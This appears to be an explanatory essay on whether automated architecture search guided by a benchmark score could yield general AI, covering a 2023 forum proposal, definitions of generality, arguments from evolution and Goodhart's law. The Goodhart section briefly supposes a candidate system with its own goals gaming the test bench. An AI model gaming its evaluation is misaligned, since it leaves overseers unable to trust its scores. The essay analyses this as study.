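# Can searching for AI designs by benchmark score produce general intelligence?

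## The proposal and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. One way to forecast its arrival is to ask when researchers will understand intelligence well enough to build it. A proposal from AI forecasting doesn't depend on that understanding. Somebody builds a test that only a general intelligence could pass, and software searches through possible AI designs and keeps those that score best, whether or not they resemble a human mind. If this works, AGI arrives a year or two after someone pays for the test and the computers.

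A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. An architecture is the design of an AI system, which consists of its components, how they connect and how they learn. It doesn't include what the system has learned, so a system trained on French and one trained on chess can have the same architecture. Architecture search is an automated process that proposes architectures, trains and scores them, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Each design it proposes and scores is called a candidate.

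Suppose a benchmark has three tasks (sorting numbers, describing photographs, and answering questions about a paragraph) and the score is the average percentage correct. A design has three settings: the number of layers in its neural network (4, 8 or 16), the kind of layer (A or B), and whether it has a memory module. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible designs, or architectures. The search trains four at random, and they score 31, 35, 52 and 58. The two best have B layers and the other two have A layers, so the search next trains the four remaining B designs, the best of which scores 66. This works without anyone knowing why B layers help, but one of the four untried A designs might have scored 70. Training all twelve would be easy, but thirty settings with ten options each give 10^30 designs, too many to train, so the search has to use the scores to choose which ones to try.

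### The proposal of 2023

An anonymous commenter made the proposal in early 2023, in online discussions of AI risk and timelines. One discussion followed *AGI in sight* (2023), a February 18 post in which the AI company Conjecture put a significant probability on AGI within five years. Another followed *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a February 20 episode of the Bankless podcast with a theorist who expects advanced AI to kill everyone.

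The central part is the test bench, a broad benchmark on which a high score would mean that the system is an AGI. The commenter required tasks that a computer can grade and that people can also attempt, which gives a human score for comparison. The tasks should be so hard that an average person scores far below the maximum and even the top one per cent fall short of it. Each task needs enough variations that no system can memorise them all. Together, the tasks should cover sound, vision, text and a robot's sense of its own body.

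A higher score should mean "more AGI". The scoring rule might start from the average error over all tasks, but the commenter wanted much of the weight on tasks new to the system, especially those that combine several skills. A design that has learned 100 games and plays the 101st very well on its first attempt earns far more than one that has to practise. So does a system that has handled fine wire with a robot arm and passed the exams of an electronics course, then builds a working circuit in simulation on its first attempt. The rule also takes points away from complicated, specialised designs.

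The designs are built from a library of software modules, each implementing a technique from a published paper. A short file lists a design's modules and the connections between them, so editing the file produces a new design without new code. The commenter reasoned that most AI papers reuse techniques from a finite stock, so the library would cover what researchers have already tried, plus a very large number of untried combinations.

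A learning program fills in the file at the start. The search trains the candidates, runs them on the test bench, picks several top scorers that differ from one another, and has them propose the next round. Later, "design a better AGI" becomes a task on the test bench, so skill at designing AI counts towards the score. A candidate that proposes a design already on record gets the detailed results immediately.

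The commenter thought that such a search, given a large computing budget, could cover more techniques in a year or two than human researchers have since the field began. The commenter therefore forecast that AGI would come two years after the search begins, whether it begins in 2030 or 2098.

The commenter named three requirements. Building a good test bench takes a great deal of human labour. Training one candidate takes a great deal of computing power, since it may consist of several large neural networks and be larger than any model of the time. Engineers also have to write the framework and fill the library from most of the AI literature. Training looks like the most difficult requirement, because it has to be repeated for every candidate unless candidates share trained components. The commenter also held that scale was the only thing that had mattered in AI so far, and that the whole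 field had run no more than about ten full-scale experiments. These views are hard to reconcile with the plan. If scale is what matters, a search over many small designs may test the wrong thing, and a search over many large ones would cost more than anyone had spent.

### A critic's reply

In the discussion of the Bankless episode, a critic with a doctorate in computer science disputed that this loop does what AI researchers do. The commenter expected candidates to improve until they reached the maximum score on the test bench, and to level off somewhat above human ability, because the tests were written by people, whose understanding is finite. The critic agreed that scores on a fixed set of tasks eventually stop distinguishing better candidates from worse ones, but argued that human researchers who exhaust a benchmark write a harder one. A system with the abilities of a good researcher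 should be able to do the same, so it would not have to level off there. If it cannot, people with another three to five years of research could achieve something that the system never could, and it would be odd to call it superhuman even in a weak sense.

The commenter answered that these systems would have no goals of their own and would write new tests only when someone asked them to. People would extend the test bench as systems failed in the real world. For example, if a factory robot failed because of a piece of chewing gum, they would add chewing gum to the factory simulator.

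So both sides expected the tests to keep growing, but they disagreed about who would extend them. The critic's point still applies, because writing better tests is hard to turn into a task on the test bench. To grade that task automatically, the designers would need a rule that separates better tests of general intelligence from worse ones. If they had such a rule, they would already have used it to build the test bench.

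A participant in another discussion raised the related difficulty that some things people want from an AGI, such as solutions to open problems in mathematics, offer no rewards for partial progress to guide a search. Mathematics may have been a poor example, since a computer can check a formal proof. The difficulty is more serious for work whose quality only people can judge, and which takes them a long time to judge.

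### Three claims in one

The proposal bundles together three claims that could come apart.

- Search can find such a system. Somewhere among the possible designs there is a general intelligence, and scores on the test bench lead towards it at a price that somebody can pay.
- The system need not work like a mind. It can do without human cognitive mechanisms, the processes by which people perceive, learn and reason, so long as it gets the results. The commenter was frank about this: engineers would give up trying to understand such complicated machines and find working ones by trial and error. The search would not rule out humanlike designs (the commenter thought that the space would even include emulations of human brains), but nothing in the score would favour them.
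- The score would reveal it. Anyone who saw a sufficiently high number on the test bench could conclude that the system was general.

A search might find a general intelligence and discard it because a system trained narrowly for the benchmark scored two points higher. Or the score might be an excellent guide, but every candidate worth testing might be too expensive to train. The search also relies more heavily on the score because it doesn't require designs to work the way humans do. People trust exam results partly because they know roughly how other people arrive at answers, and they lack that knowledge about a design that works differently.

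The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The standard worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Judging the construct validity of the test bench requires a definition of general intelligence, and researchers have given at least four different ones.

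### Four accounts of generality

#### Performance across many tasks

The plainest account is an average. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a whole environment of tasks:

E_G(M) = E[f_M(t)], with each task t drawn from the distribution Q

Here f_M(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability that each task appears. If half of all tasks are programming, where a model scores 0.8, and half are translation, where it scores 0.4, its generality is 0.6. By this definition, a model succeeds if its average score over tasks drawn from Q is high, regardless of how it achieves that score.

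The paper distinguishes this from performance on a fixed subset of tasks, which it calls stability. In a thought experiment, an engineer builds a robot for handball and badminton that excels at both but fails at polo. A test bench is also a fixed subset, and the proposal treats the score on it as an estimate of the average over Q. This is reasonable if the designers draw their tasks at random from Q, but less so if they pick tasks because a computer can grade them. The 2023 commenter dealt with this by choosing a convenient Q that included industry, construction, driving, logistics and software but excluded writing a good novel.

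Dhar and colleagues also argue that an average alone hides too much, because two models can have the same mean even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, measure the spread S of that curve, and take 1/S as a direct measure of generality. A small spread means that the model succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly as difficulty rises.

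This number cannot be the only score in a search. Under the paper's formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a generality of about 0.11. A search that maximised 1/S would fill up with systems that solve only easy tasks, so it also needs to measure how hard the tasks are that each system solves.

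#### Reward over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into a sentence that Dhar and colleagues quote: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In 2007 Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E

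- π is the agent, that is, the system under assessment, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
- μ is an environment: anything that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated stock market.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total rewards of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
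- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is thus a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

On this account, an agent succeeds if it collects high rewards in a great many environments, especially simple ones. The formula does not mention human beings, so it fits the claim that a general intelligence need not work like a mind. It is less useful for building a test bench. No program can compute K for every environment, so any real test is an approximation, and the weights depend on the programming language used to measure length. There is also little reason to expect the environments with the shortest programs to resemble the work that people want done.

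#### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is poor evidence, because developers can buy it. With enough training data, or enough knowledge written in by hand, they can reach almost any level at a given task and end up with a system that is useless at the next one. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out the weights and averages in his formula, the credit for a task comes to

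generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the training it has received since. Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the test situations differ from anything in that training.

Two candidates might both win 80 per cent of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The average-performance account ranks them equally, while Chollet's ranks the quick learner far higher. The 2023 scoring rule is closer to Chollet's account because it gives a bonus for the 101st game, and his ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to test for learning efficiency. In practice, this is hard to measure because someone has to know what each system has already seen. The commenter acknowledged this problem with law-school entrance exams, saying that the interesting candidate is one that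 passes without having read about them, but that training on all available text is easier.

#### A profile of human faculties

In the remaining account, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the theory as a hierarchy, with a general factor at the top (a single dimension behind much of the shared variation in scores), broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten components from the theory, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

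OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent on this scale and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. The component scores behind these totals are very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in two components and zero in long-term memory storage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory specifies the domains, but whoever builds the test chooses how to weight and combine the scores. Averaging the component scores gives GPT-5 its 57 per cent, while multiplying them, on the view that a general intelligence needs every component, would give it zero.

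Hendrycks and colleagues also left six physical or sensory abilities on the psychologists' list out of their faculty scale, including touch and the sense of one's own movement. The 2023 commenter wanted the test bench to include robot tasks, so a system could reach 100 per cent on the faculty scale and still fail those tasks.

Google DeepMind published its own version in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and neuroscience for a framework that compares AI systems with people ability by ability. Legg, whose formula appears above, is a co-author. The announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists ten abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition (knowledge about one's own thinking). The protocol, reproduced in *On Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),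 first tests AI systems on a broad suite of tasks that developers have not seen. A demographically representative sample of adults then takes the same tasks, and each AI system is placed within the human range for each ability. Google released the framework before its tests and launched a public hackathon to build them.

These profiles describe what a system can do and do not require it to work as a brain does, so a machine may store memories by any method, provided that it can store them. In the 2023 proposal, the commenter wanted the machine to forget everything at the end of each session, because accumulated state makes software unreliable. Such a machine might still have an excellent average on tasks that fit into one session, but on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues it would presumably score zero for long-term memory storage and could not pass 90 per cent. The critic also hesitated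 to call a system without memory an AGI, since other human abilities build on memory.

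## Theoretical arguments about finding intelligence by search

The proposal claims that a general intelligence need not work like a human mind and that an automated search could find one. Researchers were arguing over both claims long before 2023. People on each side reason mostly from things that already exist, such as aeroplanes, chess programs and the brain.

### Matching an ability without copying it

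One AI forecaster compares AI with the aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. In this account, the inventors of powered flight lacked an engine light enough for its power, and their ignorance of how birds fly mattered little. The forecaster imagines a sceptic of the time pointing out, correctly, that birds flap, that they feel small eddies in the air and respond by instinct, and that nobody knows how they steer or soar so far. In the forecaster's historical data, engines improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the point where they matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. On this reading, the Wright brothers' insights decided who flew first but had little effect on the decade in which it happened. In AI, the quantities comparable to engine power and weight would be the size of a neural network and the length of its training.

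Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would serve human purposes. The brain would therefore look intricate whether or not AGI was hard to build. Anyone who objects that machines lack some feature of the brain, such as learning from few examples, has to show both that AGI requires that feature and that engineers won't reproduce it soon.

The forecaster regarded flight as only weak evidence, and readers gave reasons for caution. One cited nuclear fusion, which nature sustains only in stars. Physicists know which quantities matter for fusion (temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas) but still have no fusion power stations. Another noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, which may mean it is much harder to reach.

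AI systems have also succeeded by methods unlike human thinking. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly improved their systems in the short run by building in their own ideas of how people think. In his account, general methods that made better use of growing computing power later outperformed those systems. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and some researchers complained that people didn't play chess that way. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

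Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. In his chess and Go examples, however, "search" means looking ahead through possible moves, and people wrote the programs that did it. The history he recounts is good evidence that a machine need not copy human thought, but much weaker evidence that software can find a machine's design.

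Šprogar (2026), in *AGITB*, is more doubtful about defining general intelligence without reference to the brain, which he thinks may be premature. He argues that neuron-based systems are the only ones known to support a broad range of cognitive abilities, and sees no evidence that a fundamentally different kind of computation can produce behaviour comparable to a person's. His benchmark has twelve tests, in which a system starts with no knowledge and learns to predict streams of ten-bit signals. He knows of no current system that passes them all, but adds that passing would not make a system an AGI.

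The strength of this objection to the proposal depends on what "fundamentally different" means. Artificial neural networks borrow the idea of connected neurons, but they are usually trained in a way that probably differs from how brains learn. If they count as neuron-based, a search over neural networks already meets Šprogar's condition. If they don't, GPT-5's score of 57 per cent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues is at least partial evidence against him. Šprogar's argument also relies on a lack of examples, which is weak evidence about designs that nobody has built.

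### Evolution as an existence proof

Natural selection is the usual example of an automated search that finds good designs, because it produced the human brain without any understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that if evolution can produce human intelligence by a mechanical process, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Flight can't show that automated search works, since the Wright brothers worked out their design themselves.

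In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success shows only that producing intelligence isn't extremely hard, and engineers will find some way to do it. This version also needs an assumption about how clever engineers are, for which evolution gives no evidence. In the second, engineers repeat the evolutionary process with genetic algorithms, programs that copy, vary and select candidate solutions. The 2023 proposal is closer to the second version, though its candidates start from modules that people have written.

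Both versions assume that intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Human existence is poor evidence for this because of what philosophers call an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that studies its own origins will find that evolution succeeded, because the planets where it failed have no civilisations.

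How much this objection weakens the argument from evolution depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a person gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence is a million times more common on one hypothesis than on another, that hypothesis gets a million times the weight. This strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, but some people object that it does so almost regardless of the fossil record. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, so a hypothesis gets no extra weight just because it implies more observers. They then have to look at evidence such as when the major steps in evolution happened and which abilities evolved several times independently. Shulman and Bostrom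 conclude that, under such alternatives, the record is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But the record also rules out many ways in which that could be true, so they think evolution should still raise people's confidence in human-level AI.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, turned the evolutionary example into a research programme. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) observed that most of his colleagues were following what he called the manual path, in which researchers invent building blocks one at a time and some group eventually has to combine them into a thinking machine. He thought combining them would be enormously difficult, because a block that works well with some others may fail with the rest, and because nobody knows how to debug a machine made of dozens of opaque parts. Notable attempts until then had combined roughly six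 to thirteen blocks. Under the 2023 proposal, software would do the combining.

Clune wanted to automate much more than that. An AI-generating algorithm would learn how to produce general AI from a simple start, and it rests on three "pillars":

- Learning architectures. Software searches for the structure of the network, as in ordinary architecture search.
- Learning the learning algorithms. An outer training process produces a network that is itself good at learning new tasks, much as evolution produced animals that learn.
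- Generating learning environments. Software invents the tasks, and the order in which they appear, so that a learner always has something within reach to master.

The 2023 search automates the design of architectures, mostly picks learning algorithms from existing techniques, and leaves the learning environments to the people who write the test bench. Clune considered the environments the hardest part and the least studied.

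Clune would also have doubted selection by benchmark score, because selecting directly for intelligence seemed unrealistic to him even if someone found a way to measure it. One problem is that, for most of the search, the score doesn't show which designs are closer to intelligence. Borrowing an example from two colleagues, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, Clune notes that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by choosing those that do best on IQ tests, because they would all score zero. A worse problem is that the score can lead the search away from the designs it needs. Rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have produced the microwave oven, which came out of research on radar.

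Clune therefore preferred open-ended search, which keeps generating new challenges along with systems that solve them. His group's POET program did this on a small scale with simulated robots and obstacle courses. The program copies a course that a robot handles well and changes the copy slightly, for example by widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing robots, then trains the best of them on it. When a robot stopped improving on a course, replacing it with one trained on a different course often led to better performance.

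Shulman and Bostrom take almost the opposite view. They argue that evolution was wasteful because it didn't select specifically for intelligence, and that an engineer could avoid this waste by setting intelligence tests that gradually get harder. The 2023 proposal depends on this being true. It has an easier start than the bacteria did, since candidates made of working modules would score above zero on many tasks. But a design three changes away from an excellent one may score badly, and the search would drop it. Keeping several top scorers that differ from one another, as the commenter suggested, gives some protection against this. Clune's group does this more thoroughly with programs that keep the best candidate of each kind, such as the fastest tall robot and the fastest short one, even if one is slower than the other.

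Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that his path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but acknowledged that the manual path needs less computing power. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, argues more generally that building in fewer assumptions gives designers less to get wrong but uses more computation on uninteresting candidates. Hannun also wanted more research on evolutionary methods, but conceded that they had so far brought limited improvements and that human design usually did better. The 2023 library contains many human assumptions, which reduce the computation the search needs but make it depend on what researchers already know.

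### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case against search in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He distinguishes two roles for automated search. It can tune a design that people wrote, for example by adjusting the number of layers or the learning rate, and Byrnes expects AGI projects to do plenty of this. Or it can produce the design itself, including the algorithm and how it learns, leaving the engineers with no idea why the result works. Evolution produced the brain the second way, and Byrnes thinks AGI is unlikely to be created that way.

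His argument runs as follows.

1. Automated design works best for algorithms that are cheap to run, so that the search can try them millions of times, and too complicated for people to write.
2. A program that labels photographs fits on both counts. It runs thousands of times a second, and it has to capture endless detail about things like the shape and colour of trucks.
3. A learning algorithm fits on neither. One run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles are simple: things seen once will probably turn up again, and things are often made of other things.
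4. An AGI has to be a learning algorithm, since it should understand a subject better after reading a book about it.
5. So people will probably design the AGI's learning algorithm, as they have designed all the well-known ones.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Hannun argues the opposite, that intelligence is too complex to design by hand, and points out that researchers typically don't know why one network architecture is more accurate than another. Both views could be partly right if intelligence rests on a few principles that need many settings to make them work.

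Byrnes then goes through the ways in which an AGI could come by its knowledge of the world.

| Source of the knowledge | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| The learning procedure keeps running while people use the AGI | Likely, and similar to how people learn, but engineers write the procedure |
| Each candidate learns everything from nothing | One run takes weeks or months, perhaps over a year, so engineers would study each result and fix the design themselves |
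| Each candidate inherits knowledge from earlier ones | People must first design the structure that holds the knowledge, which settles much of how the AGI works |
| People supply the starting knowledge | People again design that structure, and the search only tunes |
| The search produces both the knowledge and a way to extend it | Possible but unlikely |

By the same reasoning, candidates in the 2023 search could share trained components only if people fixed in advance how the components fit together.

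He regards his case against the last possibility as the weakest. He sees two difficulties with it. First, the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains in training from learning anything new. If it already knows the biology textbook, it can pass the quiz without reading. Second, engineers would have to solve the central problem twice. They would need a training procedure that can build up an understanding of the world, and that procedure would have to produce a system that can do the same by other means. He expects that engineers who had the first would keep running it instead.

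Byrnes's remaining objection concerns speed. A large neural network can in principle carry out any algorithm, but only by using the operations it offers, which are mostly matrix multiplications. If an AGI needs to sort lists and its engineers don't know this, training may produce a clumsy imitation of sorting that runs far more slowly than ordinary sorting code. Byrnes expects such slowdowns to reach several orders of magnitude. The 2023 design would avoid some of them, because a module from the library could come with efficient code.

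#### Replies in the discussion

One commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored both Sutton's essay and research on evolving algorithms. In 2021, Co-Reyes and colleagues had published a search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program corrects its predictions of future reward as it runs. Byrnes answered that the search had filled in one formula, containing at most 104 bits of information by his count, within probably thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also chosen a search language that could express existing methods. Byrnes also pointed out that all the successes in Sutton's essay are learning algorithms written by people.

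Another participant questioned whether people had written every learning algorithm. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can read a few examples of a new task in its prompt and then do the task. This ability arose in training, and no programmer wrote it. Byrnes accepted that this was learning of a sort but thought it couldn't go far. A person who studies linear algebra builds concepts on top of other concepts, and he didn't believe a model could do this without changing its weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. His opponents suggested that the model could write to an external memory instead. They agreed with him that much depends on whether a capable AGI could work without changing its own weights after training.

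The participant who had brought up GPT-3 expected the loss in speed to be much less than a factor of ten, provided that engineers chose a network suited to their hardware. The same participant saw slow progress in learning to learn as a reason to raise the estimate of the computation this approach would need from about 10^28 operations (single additions or multiplications) to 10^33, but not to rule the approach out.

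Byrnes also raises an objection that is harder to answer. He thinks AGI depends on learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, as GPT-3 depended on the transformer, a network design from 2017. A library of published techniques would not contain these new algorithms. But the transformer combined existing components, including attention (a way for a network to pick out the relevant parts of its input) and connections that skip layers. A library with small enough components might have included the transformer among its untried combinations.

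### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mathematics can seem to settle the question against search. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method beats any other when the results are averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs. For a finite set of designs and possible scores,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), where the sums run over every function f

Here f gives each design a score, m is the number of different designs tried, a₁ and a₂ are any two search methods, and d is the list of scores that a search obtains.

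Suppose there are three designs, A, B and C, and each one passes or fails, giving eight possible patterns of results. A search that tries A and then C finds a passing design within two attempts in six of the eight patterns. A search that tries A and then B also succeeds in six, and no other method does better.

The theorem, however, gives all patterns equal weight. Suppose that B is halfway between A and C in design, and that similar designs tend to perform similarly, so B never differs from both of the others. This removes two patterns, pass-fail-pass and fail-pass-fail. In the remaining six, the search that tries A and then C succeeds five times and the one that tries A and then B succeeds four times, so a little structure is enough to make one method better than the other.

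Real designs have a good deal of structure. For example, adding one layer to a network usually changes its score only slightly. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the difficulty of finding intelligence depends on unknown facts about the space of algorithms, such as how far a search can get through small changes that each improve the score. The theorem doesn't cover those facts. It also gives human researchers no advantage, because they too would learn nothing from past experiments if scores followed no pattern. It does imply that a search needs assumptions that suit the designs it is searching. In the 2023 proposal, these come from the choice of modules and the rule for proposing the next design.

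### What a search would cost

Suppose the library holds 100 modules and a design uses ten of them, which is within the range Clune described. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the ten. If they are in a fixed order and each can feed any of the later ones, there are 45 possible connections, and so 2^45 ways to wire each choice. This gives about 6 × 10^26 designs.

A search limited to 5 × 10^26 operations has fewer operations than there are designs. GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, so the search could train 25 candidates of that size. If each candidate gets only 10^22 operations, the search could train 50,000, or about one in every 350 million choices of modules, even without counting the different ways to wire the modules together.

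Even in a very large space, a random search can succeed if good designs are common enough. If one design in a thousand were good enough, 50,000 random trials would find about fifty of them. If only one in a billion were, the chance of finding any would be about 1 in 20,000, and the search would need guidance from its earlier scores. Twenty-five full-size trials provide very little guidance. Picking out one of 1.7 × 10^13 choices takes 44 bits of information, and a trial that shows only whether a candidate beat the previous best supplies at most one bit. Even at one bit each, 25 trials would leave about 500,000 choices. A detailed score carries more information, but some of it is noise.

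By the same arithmetic, choosing the proposal's modules takes 44 bits and wiring them takes 45. The total of 89 is less than the 104 bits Byrnes allowed to the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues, so by his standards the 2023 search would be tuning a human design, which he considers a plausible part of the way to AGI. The commenter's expectation that engineers would give up understanding their machines also seems doubtful, because they could read the list of modules and the wiring, although what the system had learned might remain obscure.

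Repeating evolution would take vastly more computation. Shulman and Bostrom start from about 10^25 neurons in all the animals alive at one time. They estimate that simulating these neurons over a billion years of evolution within a single year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, or roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 in total. (The lower figure looks too low, since the least demanding neuron model they describe gives about 10^34 per second.) The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, the "evolution anchor", was about 10^41 operations in total, some 200 trillion times the budget above. Shulman and Bostrom think that engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but they can't tell whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Bringing Cotra's figure within the budget would take a saving of about 14 orders of magnitude, so the estimates for evolution can't show whether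 the budget is large enough for the search.

A practical search would probably test most candidates at a small scale and train only a few at full size. Half the budget would pay for 25,000 small candidates, and the other half for training the best twelve at the size of GPT-4. This saves money only if designs rank in roughly the same order at both sizes, which experiments would have to establish. A design whose advantage appears only at full size would be eliminated in the small-scale tests.

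## What selecting on an imperfect score does, in theory

A search keeps the designs with the highest scores, but no score measures ability perfectly. Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about this, but it doesn't specify how much damage to expect. The damage can range from merely overestimating the winning design's ability to gaining nothing from the whole search.

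### Four ways a score can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Its examples come mostly from weather measurement, schools and public policy, so the architecture-search examples below are only illustrations.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. A score is partly ability and partly luck, such as a favourable set of questions, so choosing the highest scorer also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant think any inexact measure will have this effect.

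In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a score and the ability it is meant to measure holds among ordinary candidates but fails among extreme ones. Suppose every task in the benchmark takes ten minutes, and ordinary designs that do well on these tasks also do well on day-long ones. The search might then find a design that gets a near-perfect score by holding every detail in a short-term memory that fills up after an hour, so it would fail on day-long tasks. Earlier results would not have revealed this problem, because no earlier design relied so heavily on that memory.

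Causal Goodhart happens when a search changes something that was only a sign of ability. Designs that are good at arithmetic might also be good at learning new games, because a good learning algorithm helps with both. If the search adds a calculator module, the arithmetic score goes up but the learning algorithm stays the same. This can happen in the 2023 proposal, where the top scorers propose new designs, but not in a search that only picks from a fixed list.

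Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. For example, researchers who want the search to choose their modules could tune them to the test bench's published tasks. A candidate that proposes the next round of designs could do something similar if it had goals of its own, though the 2023 commenter did not expect it to have any.

### The best of many candidates

To calculate the regressional case, suppose each candidate's score is its ability plus an unrelated error. Suppose also that ability and error are both standard normal, meaning they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

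The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of

n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. This is a special case of a formula that Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives for any position in the ranking. It comes to about 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.86 for a million. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the average winning score, which is about 4.6 for 1,000 candidates and 6.9 for a million.

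To find how much of this is ability, one can use a formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

expected ability = score × Var(ability) / (Var(ability) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Here the two variances are equal, so half the score is ability. The best of 1,000 candidates has an ability of about 2.3 on average, and the best of a million about 3.4.

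So the winning score is twice what it should be, but the search still works. A candidate picked at random has an average ability of 0, and the winner among a million candidates is more able than the winner among a thousand. The difference is only about 1.1, though, which is a small gain for testing a thousand times as many candidates. The winner is usually not the most able candidate, whose ability averages 3.24 in a group of 1,000.

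More careful testing can help more than a larger search. Averaging four scores with independent errors cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, and the top scorer among 1,000 candidates then has an ability of 2.9 on average. Testing 4,000 candidates once each takes the same number of tests but gives only about 2.6, and it requires training four times as many candidates, which is normally the expensive part.

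*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy the scores are can adjust for it. In this example, the adjustment is to halve every score. The search still picks the same winner, but the adjustment matters for the claim that a high score would reveal an AGI. If general intelligence required an ability of 4.5, the best of 1,000 candidates would often score above 4.5 while having only about half the required ability.

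### When errors have heavy tails

The calculation depends on the error following a bell curve, where very large values almost never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this does to selection. They assume that error is independent of ability and has a heavy tail, and that the tail of ability is sufficiently lighter. They then prove that

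E[ability | score ≥ t] → E[ability] as t → ∞

This means that as the pass mark t rises, the average ability of the candidates that pass approaches that of candidates picked at random. "Catastrophic" here means that selection gains nothing, not that it does harm. If the error has a light enough tail and ability has no upper limit, the average ability of those that pass instead grows without limit.

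To see why, suppose ability is standard normal as before, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Among a million candidates, about one has an error above 100 and about eight have errors above 50, while the candidates' abilities nearly all lie between −5 and 5. The candidate with the largest error therefore almost always wins, whatever its ability. By a rough calculation, the winner's ability averages about 0.4 among 1,000 candidates and 0.04 among a million, so the larger search gives a worse result.

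*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The example above has the same negative correlation, since the expected ability of a very high scorer is roughly 4 divided by its score.

A percentage score cannot have errors of this size, because it stops at 100. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded measure prevents the catastrophic case. But small errors can still make selection go badly wrong if they are largest for the wrong candidates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model.

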